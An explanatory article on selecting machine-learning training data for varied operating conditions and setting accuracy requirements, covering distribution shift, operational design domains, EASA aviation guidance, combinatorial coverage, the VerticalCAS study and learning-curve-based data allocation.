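# Choosing training data for a range of operating conditions, and deciding how accurate the model must be

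## What does choosing training data for many operating conditions involve?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Engineers supply many examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly match. The model is then used on new cases, and its accuracy depends heavily on whether the examples resembled those cases. Choosing training data for many operating conditions means deciding which examples to collect, and in what proportions, when the model will be used by day and by night, in clear air and in fog. No collection can cover every condition. The problem arises in aviation, road vehicles, medicine, weather forecasting and defence logistics, and in each field someone must also decide how accurate the model needs to be.

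In a 2021 US Air Force test, an experimental target-recognition program performed poorly after its input data changed. It started with data from a sensor that viewed the scene from the side and was used to search for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which was used to search for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own confidence estimates were about 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

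This is an official's spoken account, not a published study. Defense One gave no count of images and reported only that the program had performed well in the original conditions, without giving a score. The sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle also changed together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the angle alone. The gap between 25% and 90% is still instructive because a model computes its confidence from the same learned parameters as its answer, and those parameters came from the old conditions. An operator could not have detected the failure from the program's output without comparing it with the right answers.

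### Training sets, test sets and two kinds of error

Engineers divide their examples before building a model. The algorithm learns from the training set. Engineers hold back the test set so they can score the finished model on examples that played no role in building it. The simplest score is accuracy, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines as the fraction of outputs that were correct.

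A model that makes yes-or-no predictions can be wrong in two ways. A missile detector, for example, can raise a false alarm (a "false positive") when there is no missile, or miss one that is there (a "false negative"). Accuracy counts both errors alike, which can make it a nearly worthless measure. The guidebook's example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but miss every attack.

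Two other measures keep the errors apart. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, so misses lower it. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are real, so false alarms lower it. Engineers can usually buy more of one with some of the other: a model adjusted to catch more missiles will also raise more false alarms. Many studies fold the two into a single number between 0 and 1, the F1 score:

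$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. The Department of Defense warns that for most real missions they are not.

### When the conditions of use differ from the training data

A test score measures a model's performance only in the conditions the test examples came from. If those are the same easy conditions as in the training set, the score will be high but won't show how the model performs in other conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can exist from the first day, as when a model goes to a unit with a different camera, or build up as equipment ages and adversaries change their habits. Defence testers usually call the gradual kind "drift".

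To plan for shift, engineers need terms for operating conditions. An operating scenario is one set of conditions in which the model will be used, such as night driving in rain. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written statement of the limits within which the system is meant to work. A delivery vehicle's ODD might include rain and darkness but exclude snow, so night driving in rain would be one scenario within it. The training data would not need to cover snow, provided that something reliably keeps the vehicle off the road when it snows. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York, calls for sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment.

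*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a single condition, viewing angle, matters, though for buildings and not missiles. It used 27 satellite views of the same 665 square kilometres around Atlanta, all taken within five minutes on one pass, so the season, weather and buildings stayed the same while the angle changed. The researchers trained a network on views from one band of angles to outline buildings, then scored it on each band. They also trained a version on every angle. The F1 scores for their best-performing network were as follows, with angles measured from the vertical.

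| Tested on | Trained on near-overhead views | Trained on very oblique views | Trained on all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-overhead (up to 25°) | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Oblique (25° to 40°) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Very oblique (40° and over) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The network trained on near-overhead views almost stopped working on very oblique ones, and the network trained on very oblique views did nearly as badly on near-overhead ones. Oblique images are also coarser. To test whether that explained the drop, Weir and colleagues degraded every image to the coarsest resolution in the set and retrained. The all-angle network's average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, which leaves the angle, and the shadows and hidden walls that go with it, as the main cause.

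In the bottom row of the table, training on very oblique views raised the score on those views from 0.04 to 0.27, which is still less than half of what the near-overhead network scored on near-overhead views. Some conditions are hard because they were missing from the training set, and more data fixes that. Others are hard because a tower hides the building behind it, and more data may do little to help.

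*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, finds the same pattern across many aerial tasks. It collects published comparisons in which the same methods faced an easier and a harder condition, such as low and high altitude or large and small objects. Accuracy fell in the harder condition in 315 of 318 evaluations. This figure slightly overstates the pattern, because it covers only the 19 comparisons in which performance generally fell and leaves out two that went the other way. In one of those, detection from drones was easier at night than by day. In the other, the highest altitude was the easiest, probably because the angle and the mix of objects changed with it. Engineers can usually guess which scenarios will be hard, but measuring is safer.

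The size of the training set alone does not determine how well a model transfers to other data, according to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026). The benchmark tested models that find drones in heat images, each trained on one data set and scored on the others. On one of the sets, false detections rose from 3% of all detections to 76% when the model had been trained on a different set. Transfer was also lopsided. Models trained on grayscale sets did very badly on a set called LRDDv3, while a model trained on LRDDv3 did considerably better on several of the others.

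### The operational profile and average accuracy

A list of scenarios with a score for each is more informative than a single number, but it leaves out how often each scenario comes up. An operational profile includes those frequencies. John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, described it in 1993 as a complete set of the things a system will do, each with its probability of occurrence. Its purpose was to let software be tested in the way that people would use it. In slides for a later course, Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone call-forwarding product. Voice calls that were answered and involved no pager made up 0.18 of its use. The same kind of call unanswered made up 0.17, fax calls made up 0.15, and other operations made up the rest.

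For a machine-learning model the entries are operating scenarios instead of software functions. Write $w_i$ for the share of use that scenario $i$ is expected to make up, and $a_i$ for the model's accuracy in that scenario. Average accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same sum for errors. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the chance of a wrong answer in each cell, and weight that chance by the probability that the next input falls there. The total is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input from real use, and average accuracy is one minus that total.

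An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model that recognises road signs is right 96% of the time by day and 70% of the time on rainy nights. If 90% of its use is by day, then

$$A = 0.90 \times 0.96 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.934.$$

Now move the same model to a northern city in winter, where rainy nights make up 40% of its use:

$$A = 0.60 \times 0.96 + 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.856.$$

Nobody has touched the model. Its average accuracy has fallen by almost eight points because the weights changed.

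An ordinary test score equals average accuracy in use only if the test set holds the scenarios in the proportions of real use. If the engineers filled their test set half with day images and half with rainy nights, the same arithmetic would give a reported accuracy of 83%, which is wrong for both places. Zhao and colleagues point out that the proportions may well differ, since engineers normally collect training data in a balanced way. Balanced data makes sense because they want the model to do well in every category, and they often either do not know the profile yet or expect it to change.

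The profile can reverse the choice between two training sets. Weir and colleagues weight the three bands of angles equally, which gives an F1 score of 0.32 for near-overhead training data and 0.21 for very oblique data. But disaster responders cannot choose the angle of their images. The first clear, high-resolution public image of San Juan after Hurricane Maria was taken from 51.9° off the vertical. In a hypothetical case, a relief agency expects 10% of its images from near overhead, 20% from oblique angles and 70% from very oblique ones. The weighted scores become 0.15 for the near-overhead training set and 0.25 for the very oblique one. Training on all angles scores higher than either, at 0.30, though that may still be too low to be useful. These weighted scores are rough, since F1 is not accuracy and does not strictly add up across scenarios.

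### Two decisions, each waiting on the other

Engineers choose the training data, but whether 0.30 is good enough should be decided by someone who knows the consequences of an error in the work itself, such as a pilot, a clinician or a maintenance officer. That person sets the required accuracy, the level a model must reach before anyone relies on it. The requirement can be an average, a scenario floor (the lowest accuracy allowed in any single scenario), or both. A floor matters because a model with a good average can still fail badly in one scenario. According to Pentagon figures reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times in 2026, the Maven targeting system was correct about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather.

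The choice of data depends on the requirement, so engineers can't know which images are worth paying for until someone has stated it. Suppose the road-sign model, which gets 90% of its use by day and has an average accuracy of 93.4%, must reach an average of 95%. Engineers could raise accuracy on rainy nights from 70% to 86%, or raise daytime accuracy from 96% to about 98% and leave night accuracy unchanged. Daytime images are cheap, so a team with a deadline may well choose the second option. But if the requirement also sets a minimum of 85% in every scenario, the team has to collect images on rainy nights.

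The requirement also affects the training procedure. A training algorithm works by improving a numerical measure of success, which determines how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Even a data set with many missiles will not help much if the algorithm learns from it under the wrong penalties. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to check that the measure reflects the relative importance of precision and recall to the warfighter, which in practice means asking warfighters.

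The accuracy requirement should also depend on the data, because a requirement set without regard to the data may be impossible to meet. In the Atlanta experiment, no network scored above 0.27 on very oblique views, whatever angles it had trained on. A user who insisted on 0.50 for those views could not get a suitable system from those images and networks. The user could pay for different data, wait for better methods, or redraw the ODD to exclude angles above 40°. Redrawing the ODD would make the requirement easier to meet, but the system would be useless for the picture of San Juan. Users could also lower the requirement if they decide that a weak first look at a flooded city is better than none. An engineer can explain the consequences of each option, but has no special authority to choose among them.

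A requirement can also be impossible to check. If the test set has no examples of a scenario, $a_i$ has no measured value for it, so neither the average nor the floor can be calculated reliably. Leaving the scenario out of the sum amounts to assuming that the model does as well there as it does elsewhere. A test of the Air Force program on oblique views of single missiles would have relied on that assumption.

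## How are operating conditions described, and how is it checked that the data cover them?

The ODD usually starts as a plain list of the conditions that matter, such as weather, light and altitude. If viewing angle isn't on the list, a team can't notice that its data set lacks oblique views. To turn the list into a specification for data, engineers give each condition a range of values, divide the range into bands, and record which band each example falls in. They can then measure coverage, the share of the specified conditions, or of combinations of them, that the data contain.

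### From a list to a data specification

Take an invented case. A team is building a camera system that warns drivers of obstacles, and it settles on four conditions.

| Condition | Values | Where each record's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | a person who watches the video |
| Time of day | day, twilight, night | clock and position, which give the height of the sun |
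| Road type | city street, country road, motorway | position, matched to a map |
| Speed | under 30, 30 to 60, over 60 km/h | the car's speed log |

Teams can easily leave the last column until too late. If a team buys a million images with no recorded time or position, it has to guess from the pictures when sorting them by time of day or road type. It may then be unable to show that it has images of motorways at twilight, even if it has plenty.

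The bands are a matter of judgement. "Fog" includes both a light haze and a night when the driver can barely see the end of the bonnet. If the team collects only haze, fog will still count as covered. Splitting fog by visibility would fix that, but the team would then have more bands to fill.

In aviation, the list of operating conditions comes from earlier documents. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the model's ODD from a concept of operations (how people will use the system), an operational domain (the conditions the whole system must handle) and a breakdown of the system's functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks the company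 seeking approval to define the parameters of the model's ODD and trace each one to a corresponding condition for the whole system, where one exists.

Some parameters have no such parent. A camera, for example, adds brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes, which a pilot's description of the weather would not include. The model's range can also be narrower than the aircraft's. A landing aid might work only in good visibility even though the aircraft can land in fog. EASA wants experts in the system and in the model to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

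### Four properties of a good data set

Once the team has the list, it still needs to know what requirements the data must meet. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy divides data sufficiency into four properties.

Data are *relevant* if they match the place and purpose of use. Pictures of German road signs are not relevant to a system that will drive in Britain. Data are *complete* if they contain suitable distributions and combinations of features across the conditions of use. As an example of incomplete data, the Centre describes a set of animal photographs in which the background correlates with the species. A network can score well on these photographs by recognising the background instead of the animal.

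*Balanced* data have a reasonable number of examples in each class, such as lorries or bicycles. *Accurate* data are free of faulty measurements and wrong labels. Accuracy also covers the software that collected and processed the data.

A data set can be balanced but incomplete. For example, a set with 5,000 pictures of lorries and 5,000 of bicycles is balanced, but if every bicycle picture was taken in the daytime, the set is incomplete for a system that works at night. Balance can be checked from the data set alone, but judging completeness also requires an ODD to describe the conditions in which the model will work.

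The Centre applies the same four properties to the data that an independent team uses to verify the model, because the training and verification data could otherwise have the same gap. The definitions describe what to look for but set no thresholds, so a team must decide how much is enough.

### An ODD built around data

Road-vehicle engineers usually describe an ODD through scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an aircraft's ODD through the data that the model can receive. Its parameters fall into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature, wind and dust, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the aircraft. System health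 parameters specify whether the model must keep working when a sensor fails or a part wears out. These are easy to forget, because records from a well-maintained test aircraft will contain few failures.

They then sort possible inputs by where they fall relative to the limits. Their example is a system for use during takeoff, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The example has too few takeoff records from below sea level to train on, so the model's own range starts at sea level.

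| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | limits that cannot occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
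| Outlier | outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | an error that lands inside the ODD | the same record with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | inside the ODD only because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, treated like Mach 0.225 because nobody listed air temperature |

The model has to be right on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases. Engineers should keep all other data out of the training set, which is hard when a bad record looks like a good one. For example, a scaling error might record an altitude of 20,000 feet as 2,000 feet, which is also plausible. EASA wants every record to be traceable to its source through each processing step, and every step to be reproducible, which helps engineers find such errors.

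Novelty is harder to detect, because the record contains no error. Mach number depends on air temperature as well as speed, so a model given only altitude and Mach number can receive an ordinary-looking input when the air temperature is unlike that in its training data. It can then give an answer that suits other conditions. A monitor on the aircraft may also miss this because, as Kaakai and colleagues point out, if the engineers had known which feature to monitor, they would have put it in the ODD.

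The same example shows how people revise an ODD after writing it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. The engineers can restrict the system to other aircraft, or they can raise the limit to Mach 0.5 and collect data for the added range. If nobody asks about cargo aircraft at the start, people will discover the gap when the system is in service.

The model's ODD excludes takeoffs from below sea level only because the records are missing, even though the system's specification includes them. Amsterdam's main airport lies slightly below sea level, so the restriction would matter to some users. *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Safety Critical ML Applications* (Hans-Martin Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports the same practice among people who develop machine-learning models for critical applications. In interviews,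 they said that guidelines for selecting data are missing and that the design domain depends on the data available. The interviews show that the practice exists, but they can't show how common it is.

Users can work with a smaller ODD if they know about it. The danger is that a team will write its ODD by looking at its data, in which case it will always find that the data cover the ODD.

Kaakai and colleagues' scheme sorts data, and they did not test a model with it. It came from an industry committee that was writing a standard, and they say it will be validated largely by agreement within that committee and endorsement from regulators. In 2023 they noted that aviation had no established process for checking that data cover an operational design domain (ODD).

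### What EASA and the standards ask for

EASA's concept paper describes part of such a process. To check completeness, engineers can divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and count the records in each box. To check that the data are representative, they can compare the spread of simple parameters, such as altitude or time of day, with the spread expected in use. The test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and the evaluation of the trained model should cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

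EASA wants a separate test set, ideally from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of safe flight. Preferring real data is a sensible precaution because a simulator can omit conditions that its builders overlooked.

The paper does not define the "necessary level". It warns that engineers often lack reliable information about how conditions are distributed in the ODD, and that they must judge completeness case by case, which usually takes a lot of expert work. An applicant can therefore predict the regulator's questions but doesn't know what number the regulator will accept.

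The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still being developed. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The EASA notice presents the proposed rules as a response to the EU AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments on the rules closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

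The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. The limits of the ODD will matter more in such operations, because an absent human cannot notice, for example, that the fog has become thicker than any in the training data.

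Authorities can ask questions before the rules are in place. EASA suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data sets, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions.

Industry is writing its own standards. SAE in the US and EUROCAE in Europe have been jointly developing AS6983, a process standard for aircraft products that use AI, which was still a draft when Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023. For road vehicles, ISO 34503 sets out how to describe an ODD, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI. Both were also drafts then, and ISO published them in 2023 and 2024. Kaakai and colleagues argue that aircraft makers cannot simply adopt the road standards, because aviation is regulated differently, requires stricter assurance and has its own established engineering practices.

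### Counting combinations

EASA's phrase about pairs of parameters points to a method from software testing called combinatorial coverage. The invented camera system has four weather values and three values for each of the other conditions, so it has

$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 108$$

full combinations. A team could perhaps collect all 108. With 20 conditions of four values each there would be about 1.1 trillion, and nobody could.

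Software testers often settle for pairs, because many faults appear whenever two particular settings occur together, whatever the other settings are. If condition $i$ has $v_i$ values, the number of pairs is

$$\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j.$$

For the camera system, weather forms 12 pairs of values with each of the other three conditions, and any two of those three form 9, so the total is $3 \times 12 + 3 \times 9 = 63$. The system with 20 conditions has 3,040 pairs, which is manageable.

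Covering every pair of conditions is easy because each record contains several pairs. An image of a snowy motorway at night at 50 km/h contains six: snow with night, snow with motorway, night with motorway, and each of these three with the speed. Twelve well-chosen images can score 100% by including all 63 pairs, but they would leave out 96 of the 108 full combinations and be far too few to train a network.

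A data set can score high on coverage and still lack an important condition. Suppose the team has a large data set that lacks only snow at night. It contains 62 of the 63 pairs, or 98%. The missing pair rules out nine full combinations, one for each combination of road type and speed, so the set still contains 99 of the 108, or 92%. Yet drivers may most need a warning in snow at night, and the score gives that pair the same weight as fog on a country road.

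Weighting the pairs by the operational profile would make this worse, because snowy nights are rare and their absence would lower the coverage figure even less. Weighting by danger would help, but someone would have to supply the weights. It is simpler to list the missing pairs and show them to someone who drives in winter, who would quickly notice that snowy nights are missing, which the 98% figure doesn't show.

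A team can also make the opposite mistake of counting combinations as missing when they cannot occur, such as snow in a city where it never snows or an aircraft taking off from a runway at 15,000 feet. The team will then look for data that do not exist. Engineers have to remove these combinations before they calculate the score, and give a reason for each removal. The score also covers only combinations of listed conditions, so it leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of.

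### A method for ODDs with many dimensions

Removing combinations becomes the main task when there are many continuous parameters. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose a five-step procedure for doing this. They interpret EASA's guidance as requiring complete coverage, although its wording is less strict.

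1. Combine parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that no dangerous distinction disappears.
2. Work out which of the remaining parameters depend on one another, and whether the link is a law of physics or only a pattern in past data.
3. Remove the combinations that cannot happen or do not matter for safety. Combinations that are merely improbable stay in, unless the certifying authority agrees to drop them.
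4. Divide each parameter into bands, with narrower bands where small differences affect safety more.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one data point. If any cell is empty, create a scenario for it, run it, and count again.

A cell here is one band of every parameter taken together. Writing $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ for the cells that survive the deletions, the coverage is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|},$$

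and the data are sufficient only when it equals 1. The fourth step involves a trade-off. Wide bands can hide a gap, as the single band for fog did, and narrow ones multiply the cells until nobody can fill them.

Stefani and colleagues applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its inputs are the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bands respectively gives 55,296,000 cells. They then reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to a single band each, which left 192,000 cells.

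Physics removed many more. Two aircraft are in conflict if their altitudes differ by less than 100 feet at the closest point. In the simulations the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With $\tau$ seconds to go, a conflict is possible only if the difference in altitude, in feet, is no more than

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau).$$

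The researchers removed encounters in which the pilot's aircraft couldn't reach the other aircraft's altitude before the two were closest. For example, another aircraft 1,000 feet above is no danger ten seconds before that point. When about 26 seconds or more remain, this rule keeps the whole range of altitudes. The researchers also removed encounters in which the pilot's aircraft was already moving away from the other's altitude. Together, the two rules cut the number of cells by 60%, to 76,416.

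They then checked 1.97 million rows of simulation data from their earlier work. The data covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 left after the cuts (2.62%). Nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD, so the low figures are not a failing, but they show that the size of a data set reveals little about its coverage. Each occupied cell held about 300 rows on average, while more than 96% of the cells held none. More than two-thirds of the occupied cells were among those the researchers later removed as impossible or harmless.

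The reduction keeps every combination that matters for safety, as the researchers claim, only if the other aircraft flies level. If it can climb and descend as fast as the pilot's own, the two can close the gap twice as quickly, and the whole range of altitudes becomes relevant from about 13 seconds instead of 26. The rule about moving away also fails, because a pilot descending below another aircraft is still in danger if that aircraft is descending faster. The largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from simplifying two variables, not from physics. A network that gives bad advice only after one particular piece of earlier advice could pass a check that groups all earlier advice together.

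The method can still be useful, but a reviewer should examine the reasons for each deletion more than the final percentage. Stefani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its five variables are few compared with the dozens that a camera might need. They didn't need to use the grouping step or any statistical dependencies, which are meant to make large ODDs manageable. The method also needs parameters whose values engineers can put in order. Time of day can be converted to a light level, but city streets, country roads and motorways have no obvious order.

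Stefani and colleagues review another measure, which draws a convex hull (the tightest outline without dents) around the data and treats everything inside as covered, so it misses gaps in the middle. They also discuss an earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, which divided the ODD into subspaces and checked that each held enough examples. The project's demonstration combined only two lists, mission patterns and operating environments, and people judged the result by looking at a plot.

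### Does better coverage make a model more accurate?

A cell counts as covered as soon as one data point falls in it, whether or not the model gives the right answer there. Stefani and colleagues compare this with an old point about software testing. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell is like running the code. It is necessary for finding an error but not sufficient, so a model may still be wrong throughout a fully covered ODD.

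The researchers did not test whether a network improves when trained on data that cover the operating conditions better. The comparison on the Atlanta satellite images comes closer to such a test, though only for viewing angle. The network trained on all viewing angles had a higher average score than the one trained on near-overhead views, but it also trained on more images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from that of training set size.

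The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year project for EASA that tried out a range of existing tools. The consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. It tried the tools first on small, easy data sets, then on larger ones it knew well, and finally on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

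None of the methods could measure any of the factors separately. The consortium calls the information from the methods "fuzzy" and says that experts must interpret it, although the methods do help to structure the work. The experiments gave results for tables of numbers and for images, but those on speech were unhelpful, even though covering different accents clearly matters there. The transcription task involved controllers who spoke English with French, Chinese and other accents, and the aim was to keep errors to about one word in ten whatever the accent.

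The link between a coverage score and accuracy in the field therefore remains mostly an assumption. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could draw several training sets of the same size but with different coverage from one large collection, train the same network on each, and measure each network's accuracy on data collected later in real use. If accuracy rose with coverage, a team would have some reason to collect data for the last few empty cells. Until such a test is done, the best argument for measuring coverage is that it shows a team which conditions, such as snow at night, it has no data on.

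### Conditions that matter to people and conditions that matter to a network

All of this assumes that people have listed the conditions that change the network's answers, and they may not have. People divide driving into rain and sunshine because they notice rain, but a low sun on a wet road or a new brand of headlight may change the network's sensor input more than rain does. For the animal photographs, listing "species" and "time of day" would not have revealed that the network was using the background.

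A more technical version of the objection concerns how a network represents images. The network turns each image into an internal list of numbers, and its answer depends on where that list falls among those of other images. Stefani and colleagues accept that two scenes with different meanings may have lists that are close together, while two nearly identical scenes have lists that are far apart. Data that fill every cell of the ODD can therefore be crowded into one part of the network's internal space and nearly absent from another. EASA concedes a related point, that simple parameters may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can write down every possible background.

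Engineers can extend the list with brightness, contrast and blur. These properties are closer than "dusk" to what a camera network receives, and engineers can compute them from the images without labels. This only partly solves the problem, because they still have to guess which properties to compute.

Another method is to compare data sets directly, without naming any conditions. EASA describes a separate program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended conditions. The program needs no labelled examples, only data known to come from inside or outside those conditions, so it is fairly easy to check. However, it can report a mismatch without explaining it, so a team that learns that its new images are unusual still has to find out why before it can collect more of them.

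The ODD also has to describe conditions in terms people can recognise, even if those terms describe the network's difficulties badly, because it is partly a set of instructions to people. A dispatcher can keep a vehicle in the depot when it snows, and a pilot can switch off a landing aid in fog. Neither can act on being told that an input lies in a sparse region of a network's internal space. An automatic monitor might respond to that information by handing control back to a person, but only after the vehicle has entered the snow.

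This suggests using both kinds of description. The MLEAP Consortium bases the assessment on both the ODD and the trained model. The ODD guides data collection beforehand, and the model's behaviour afterwards shows what to correct. In the invented camera case, suppose the system finds 95% of obstacles in half of the images of rainy city streets at night and only 60% in the other half, although all these images belong to the same scenario in the ODD. If the team looks through the failures and finds that most show light from shop windows reflected in puddles, its list was missing a condition. The team can add reflections as a fifth condition, label its existing images for it, and collect more where the new cells are empty.

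## How much data should each scenario get?

A coverage check shows which scenarios have no data, but a single image of fog is enough to pass it. The team must also decide how many images to collect for each scenario, and on a fixed budget, every extra image of fog means one fewer of clear weather. The right number depends on how quickly the error falls as the team adds examples, how often the scenario occurs, and whether the requirement is for average accuracy or for a minimum in every scenario.

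### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the size of its training set. To draw one, engineers train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples of their data and score each version on the same test set. The error usually falls roughly as a power of the number of examples:

$$e(n) = b\,n^{-p} + c$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $b$ sets the scale and $p$ sets how fast the error falls. The last term, $c$, is the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind the team adds.

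If $p$ is 1, doubling the examples halves the part of the error above $c$. Halving it takes four times as many examples if $p$ is 0.5, and 32 times as many if $p$ is 0.2. In every case, each added example reduces the error less than the one before. With an error of $100/n$, going from 1,000 examples to 2,000 cuts the error from 10% to 5%, and the next 1,000 only cut it to 3.3%.

Koshute, Zook and McCulloh (2021), in *Recommending Training Set Sizes for Classification*, fitted curves of this form to 20 public data sets, most of them small tables of measurements. They calculated how many examples would bring a model within five points of its best possible accuracy, with 90% confidence. The number ranged from about 50, for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, to almost 19,000, for recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet. They recommend 3,000 examples for a task with two possible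 answers and 10,000 or 30,000 for a task with more than two.

These figures are rough guides. The figure of 30,000 comes from a group of only two data sets. The figure of 10,000 comes from a set of 2,126 fetal heart records, for which the fitted curve gave a requirement of 7,598, far beyond the data. Image tasks can need much more. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), a network needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A team learns more from drawing its own curve for each scenario.

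### The best mix for the average

Separate curves are not quite enough, because a model that trains on clear weather also learns things that help it in fog. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore let a group's error depend on two counts. For scenario $i$, with $n_i$ examples of its own in a training set of $N$,

$$e_i = \frac{d_i}{n_i^{\,p}} + \frac{t_i}{N^{\,q}} + c_i.$$

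The number $d_i$, the scenario's difficulty, sets how much its error depends on examples from that scenario. The middle term covers what the model can learn from any example, such as the shape of a lorry, and $c_i$ is the error that no amount of data removes.

The average error is $\sum_i w_i e_i$, where $w_i$ is the scenario's share of use in the operational profile. If the budget fixes $N$, the last two terms are the same for every training mix, so the team only has to minimise $\sum_i w_i d_i / n_i^{\,p}$. At the best mix, swapping an image of one scenario for an image of another brings no gain, which means that one more image must reduce the average error by the same amount in every scenario. That amount is approximately $p\,w_i d_i / n_i^{\,p+1}$. Setting it equal across scenarios gives each one's share of the training set:

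$$s_i = \frac{n_i}{N} = \frac{(w_i d_i)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_j (w_j d_j)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

In an invented case, the budget is 10,000 images, and clear weather makes up 90% of use and fog 10%. The error in each is $100/n$, so $p$ is 1 and the two are equally difficult. The shares are then proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 3 to 1.

| Clear images | Fog images | Error in clear weather | Error in fog | Average error |
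|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.11% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 1.33% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

The mix in the top row copies the operational profile, but it doesn't minimize even the average error. Moving 1,500 images from clear weather to fog raises the error in clear weather by 0.22 points and lowers the error in fog by 6 points, which reduces the average error although fog is nine times rarer. The equal split has the same average error as the copied profile, but a fifth of the error in fog.

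The best split also depends on difficulty and price. If fog is four times as difficult, with an error of $400/n$, the best split is 60% clear images and 40% fog. If fog images cost more, the same derivation applies with each scenario's weight divided by its price. For example, if the two conditions are equally difficult but a fog image costs nine times as much as a clear one, the best purchase is nine clear images for every fog image. This ratio happens to match the operational profile, and half the money goes on fog.

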